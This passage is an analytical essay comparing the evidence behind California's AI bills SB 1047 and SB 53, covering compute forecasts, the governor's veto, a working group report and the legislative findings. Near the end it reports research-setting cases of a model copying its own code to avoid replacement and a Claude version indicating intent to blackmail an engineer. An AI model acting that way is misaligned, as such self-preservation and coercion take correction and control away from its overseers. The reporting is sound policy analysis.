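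The claim about being too late depends on the harm being irreversible. Scharre argued in his conclusion that it could be, because developers might already have released dangerous models for anyone to download, and nobody could get them back. He reported that an open-source equivalent of GPT-3 had appeared after 14 months, and one of GPT-3.5 after seven. This is the strongest part of his argument, but neither committee's analysis quotes it.

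### What Scharre found about compute

Most of Scharre's report consists of projections. He treated growth in training compute as the product of two trends:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

Spending on the largest training runs was doubling about every 10 months, and the computing power that a dollar buys was doubling every 2.1 years. Together, these trends were doubling training compute about every seven months. Better algorithms were also doubling the efficiency of training every 8.4 months. If all three trends continued, effective compute, which counts gains in efficiency as extra compute, would double in a little under four months (calculated from Scharre's rates).

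Scharre did not expect this to last, because training costs would eventually exceed what private companies could pay. He therefore made another projection, in which spending grows more slowly each year and chips stop improving in the early 2030s.

| | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cost of the final training run (2022 dollars)** | $220 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion |
| **Training compute (operations)** | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^28 |
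| **Training compute relative to GPT-4** | 9 times | 100 times | 900 times |
| **Effective compute relative to GPT-4** | 60 times | 20,000 times | 3 million times |

He called the slowdown in spending arbitrary and the uncertainties "massive". He projected that a training run would reach 10^26 operations in early 2024, but warned that the timing would depend on the plans of a few laboratories. The first publicly released model to reach that level apparently did so about a year later than he projected.

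CNAS (2024) was less careful in the headline of its press release, where it promised AI models "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030". Scharre had projected effective compute, and he wrote that he made no predictions about the specific capabilities of such a system.

### What the staff left out

The consultants printed Scharre's recommendation without his figures. They also left out his most relevant statement about the bill's threshold, that the capabilities and risks of models trained with 10^26 operations were "at present, entirely unknown". He explained that the federal government had picked this number because it exceeded the computation used to train any model then known, not because anyone had found a hazard there. Wiener had argued much the same, so quoting Scharre on this point would have done little to weaken the supporters' case. It would also have made clear to members that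 the threshold marked the limit of existing knowledge.

Sharp and Tosney also omitted evidence that was more awkward for the bill. They warned the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) that models might fall below the cost minimum, but not that the report they were quoting suggested this could happen within two years. In that report, Scharre projected that matching the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028. SB 1047's fixed $100 million minimum would have excluded these cheaper equivalents. Even without better algorithms, his figures imply that a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by about the middle of 2025.

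The report could also have filled gaps in the staff's references. Scharre cited a 2023 study by Owen for the claim that average performance rises predictably with compute, which Wiener had left uncited. Sharp and Tosney relied on a calculation about tokens to discuss fine-tuning, while Scharre had a real case in which 19 hours of cheap training produced an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2. They also used an investment firm's blog post to put the best models at a tenth of the threshold, whereas Scharre put GPT-4 at about a fifth.

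Both analyses attribute the paragraph to CNAS, which takes no institutional positions on policy and publishes its reports as the views of their authors. Scharre acknowledged that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for the report. This does not make his projections wrong, but the staff presented one analyst's judgement to members as a think tank's.

### The governor's objection

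In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe consequences for bad actors. He also disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in regulating threats to national security.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill used a model's size and cost to decide which models it covered. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

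Newsom refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, which most naturally refers to a study that measures what successive models can do and uses the trend to estimate what later ones will do. Such an estimate would still be a forecast, so this demand falls somewhere between the two standards. He was stricter elsewhere in the message, where he wrote that a California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science", praised federal work on "demonstrable risks", and contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had just signed.

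The criticism is largely fair as a description of the staff analyses. The only trajectory analysis in either one was Scharre's, which tracked compute rather than capabilities, and the consultants omitted its data. They had little evidence on capabilities beyond METR's statement, and they left out the RAND and OpenAI experiments.

Some of Newsom's own claims had the same weakness. He gave no example of a small model more dangerous than a large one, and neither had the Chamber of Commerce's coalition in the spring. Judging a system by where it operates, as he preferred, works well for software that ranks job applicants or hospital patients but badly for weapons, because a person who asks a chatbot about growing a virus may be sitting at home.

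Newsom also did not explain how long the state could wait for a good trajectory analysis of capabilities. If nobody had yet produced one, insisting on it meant waiting, and he had just written that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### Replies from the bill's defenders

On the day of the veto, Wiener called it absurd to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence, since leading AI experts had helped to craft it. He also pointed out that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The complaint about inconsistency is reasonable, given the governor's worry about small models. The appeal to experts is weaker, because Newsom had asked for data, which the involvement of experts does not provide.

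Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) had defended the bill differently, arguing that developers already owed the public reasonable care under existing law and that SB 1047 largely clarified what that meant for the biggest models. It also said developers would design the details of their own safety protocols, so they could change their methods as the science changed.

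That is a decent answer to Newsom's demand for a law that keeps pace with the technology. A legislature also needs less proof to clarify an existing duty than to create a new one. But annual audits and a shutdown capability were new duties, and they needed their own justification.

Brookings also considered an amendment requested by Anthropic to be the bill's most significant, and said it prevented the Attorney General from suing until a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. That overstates the change, because the Attorney General could still sue for court orders, but the new limit on penalties did move enforcement towards the demonstrated standard. The bill that Newsom vetoed was therefore less anticipatory than the one staff had defended in June.

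### The working group's answer

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticised SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group released a draft report in March 2025, took public comments, and issued the final version on 17 June. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) describes the report as a set of principles for "evidence-based" legislation.

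The group did not require proof of harm before any regulation, though that phrase could suggest it did. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) drew on simulations and historical analysis as well as empirical research. They counted predictions as evidence alongside observed harm, provided that the predictions rested on historical experience or on technical methods such as modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They observed, for example, that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

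The comparison is right about the principle but makes forecasts about AI seem more reliable than they are. Physicists can calculate the effect of a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, but developers have no such theory for predicting what a language model will be able to do after ten times as much training. This is why Scharre made unpredictability one of his premises.

The group also advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The March 2024 text of SB 1047 included a similar comparison, which the Assembly committee removed in June. The group warned against relying on a single measure to set thresholds, and wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as update the threshold number.

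Its treatment of company disclosures had the most influence on what followed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its September analysis of SB 53, quotes the group's comparison with the tobacco industry, which had hidden its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The group wrote that AI companies "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". The tobacco case is a good argument for making companies share their research, but it is not evidence that AI companies have found or hidden anything comparable.

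Bommasani and colleagues summarised their approach as "trust but verify". They recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and that the state collect incident reports, which would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. A law of this kind can produce some of the evidence that lawmakers lack. Lawmakers also need less evidence to pass it, because a company loses much less by publishing a report on a harmless model than by wrongly withholding the model.

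### SB 53's findings beside SB 1047's

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Its findings are much longer than those of SB 1047, which had four clauses.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **California's lead** | Clause (a): the state leads the world in AI | Nearly the same claim |
| **Benefits** | Clause (b): potential advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science | Nearly the same list |
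| **Danger** | Clause (c): AI without proper human controls may have the potential to be used for weapons | AI developed without due care could pose catastrophic risks through misuse or malfunction, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control |
| **The state's role** | Clause (d): an essential role, with access to computing for researchers and startups | Targeted measures should balance benefits against material risks |
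| **Authority** | None | The working group and testimony at legislative hearings |
| **Current practice** | None | Major developers publish safety frameworks, but not all reporting is consistent or sufficient |
| **Smaller models** | None | They may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation |

The finding about danger now also covers loss of control, but the Legislature stated it with hardly more confidence than before. It declared only that there was concern about what advanced AI could do, gave no probability, and cited the working group's report instead of any particular test.

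The finding about current practice is the main improvement over SB 1047's findings. Anyone can check whether developers' published reports are consistent and complete, and the finding directly supports the law's main requirement, that developers publish them. SB 1047's findings did not tie a fact to a requirement in this way. The legislature acknowledged Newsom's objection in the finding about smaller models but left it for a later bill to address.

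### The sources behind SB 53

The September 2025 analysis also has a much better set of sources on risk than the committee's June 2024 analysis of SB 1047.

| Kind of source | June 2024 | September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Expert statements** | Asilomar Principles, pause letter, extinction statement, "A Right to Warn" | Extinction statement |
| **Expert reviews** | None | International AI Safety Report, working group's report |
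| **Developers' test reports** | None | System cards for GPT-4 and Claude 4 |
| **Experiments** | None | Studies of persuasion, pathogens, toxic chemicals and deceptive behaviour |
| **Compute forecasts** | Scharre's conclusion, without figures | Figures from the International AI Safety Report |
| **Doubts about rapid progress** | None | A *New York Times* article |

Yoshua Bengio led nearly 100 experts from 30 countries in writing the International AI Safety Report. He had endorsed SB 1047, so the staff were still relying on one of the same authorities, but now for a review of research rather than an endorsement.

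The experiments vary in quality. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots for an hour and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, along with advice on making them. The analysis mentions no comparison group using only the internet, so the exercise can't show how much the chatbots added, which is the marginal risk the working group cared about. The staff again left out the RAND and OpenAI experiments, which included one.

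In the chemical study, researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs to select for toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The system was specialised, not a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the study supports Newsom's warning about small models better than it supports the threshold in SB 53.

On loss of control, the staff described a model that copied its own code to avoid replacement and a version of Claude that indicated an intent to blackmail an engineer, and noted that both behaviours had occurred in research settings. These experiments were new, but the biological and chemical studies and the GPT-4 system card were available before SB 1047 reached its first committee, so some of the improvement came from better use of old material.

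The staff's claims also became more modest. In 2024 the Assembly consultants had raised human extinction on the first page of their analysis. In 2025 the staff separated harms that had already happened, such as deepfakes, from "more speculative risks", and reported "considerable disagreement among experts" about rogue AI. They borrowed the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report to describe the problem that early action may prove unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, wrote that Newsom had stressed this dilemma in his veto. Newsom had not used the term, though it describes his position fairly well.

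### What the new law asks for

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, although Newsom had objected to model size as a test, and added a revenue test of $500 million a year for the heavier duties. The consequences of crossing the threshold changed more. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but the law has no counterpart to SB 1047's general ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. Because SB 53 imposes a lighter burden, weaker evidence can justify it.

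The Legislature followed the "verify" part of the working group's advice less closely. Bennett described committee amendments that would have required annual outside audits from 2030. By September the audit requirement was gone, and developers only had to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

Late amendments to SB 53 also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The July version covered any theft of a model's weights, while the September version covered theft only if it led to death or bodily injury, and applied the same condition to loss of control. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which caused no reported injuries, might therefore not have been reportable under SB 53, though it probably would have been under SB 1047. Requiring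 an injury makes demonstrated harm the standard, and it deprives the state of reports on near misses, which would let it learn with the least harm.
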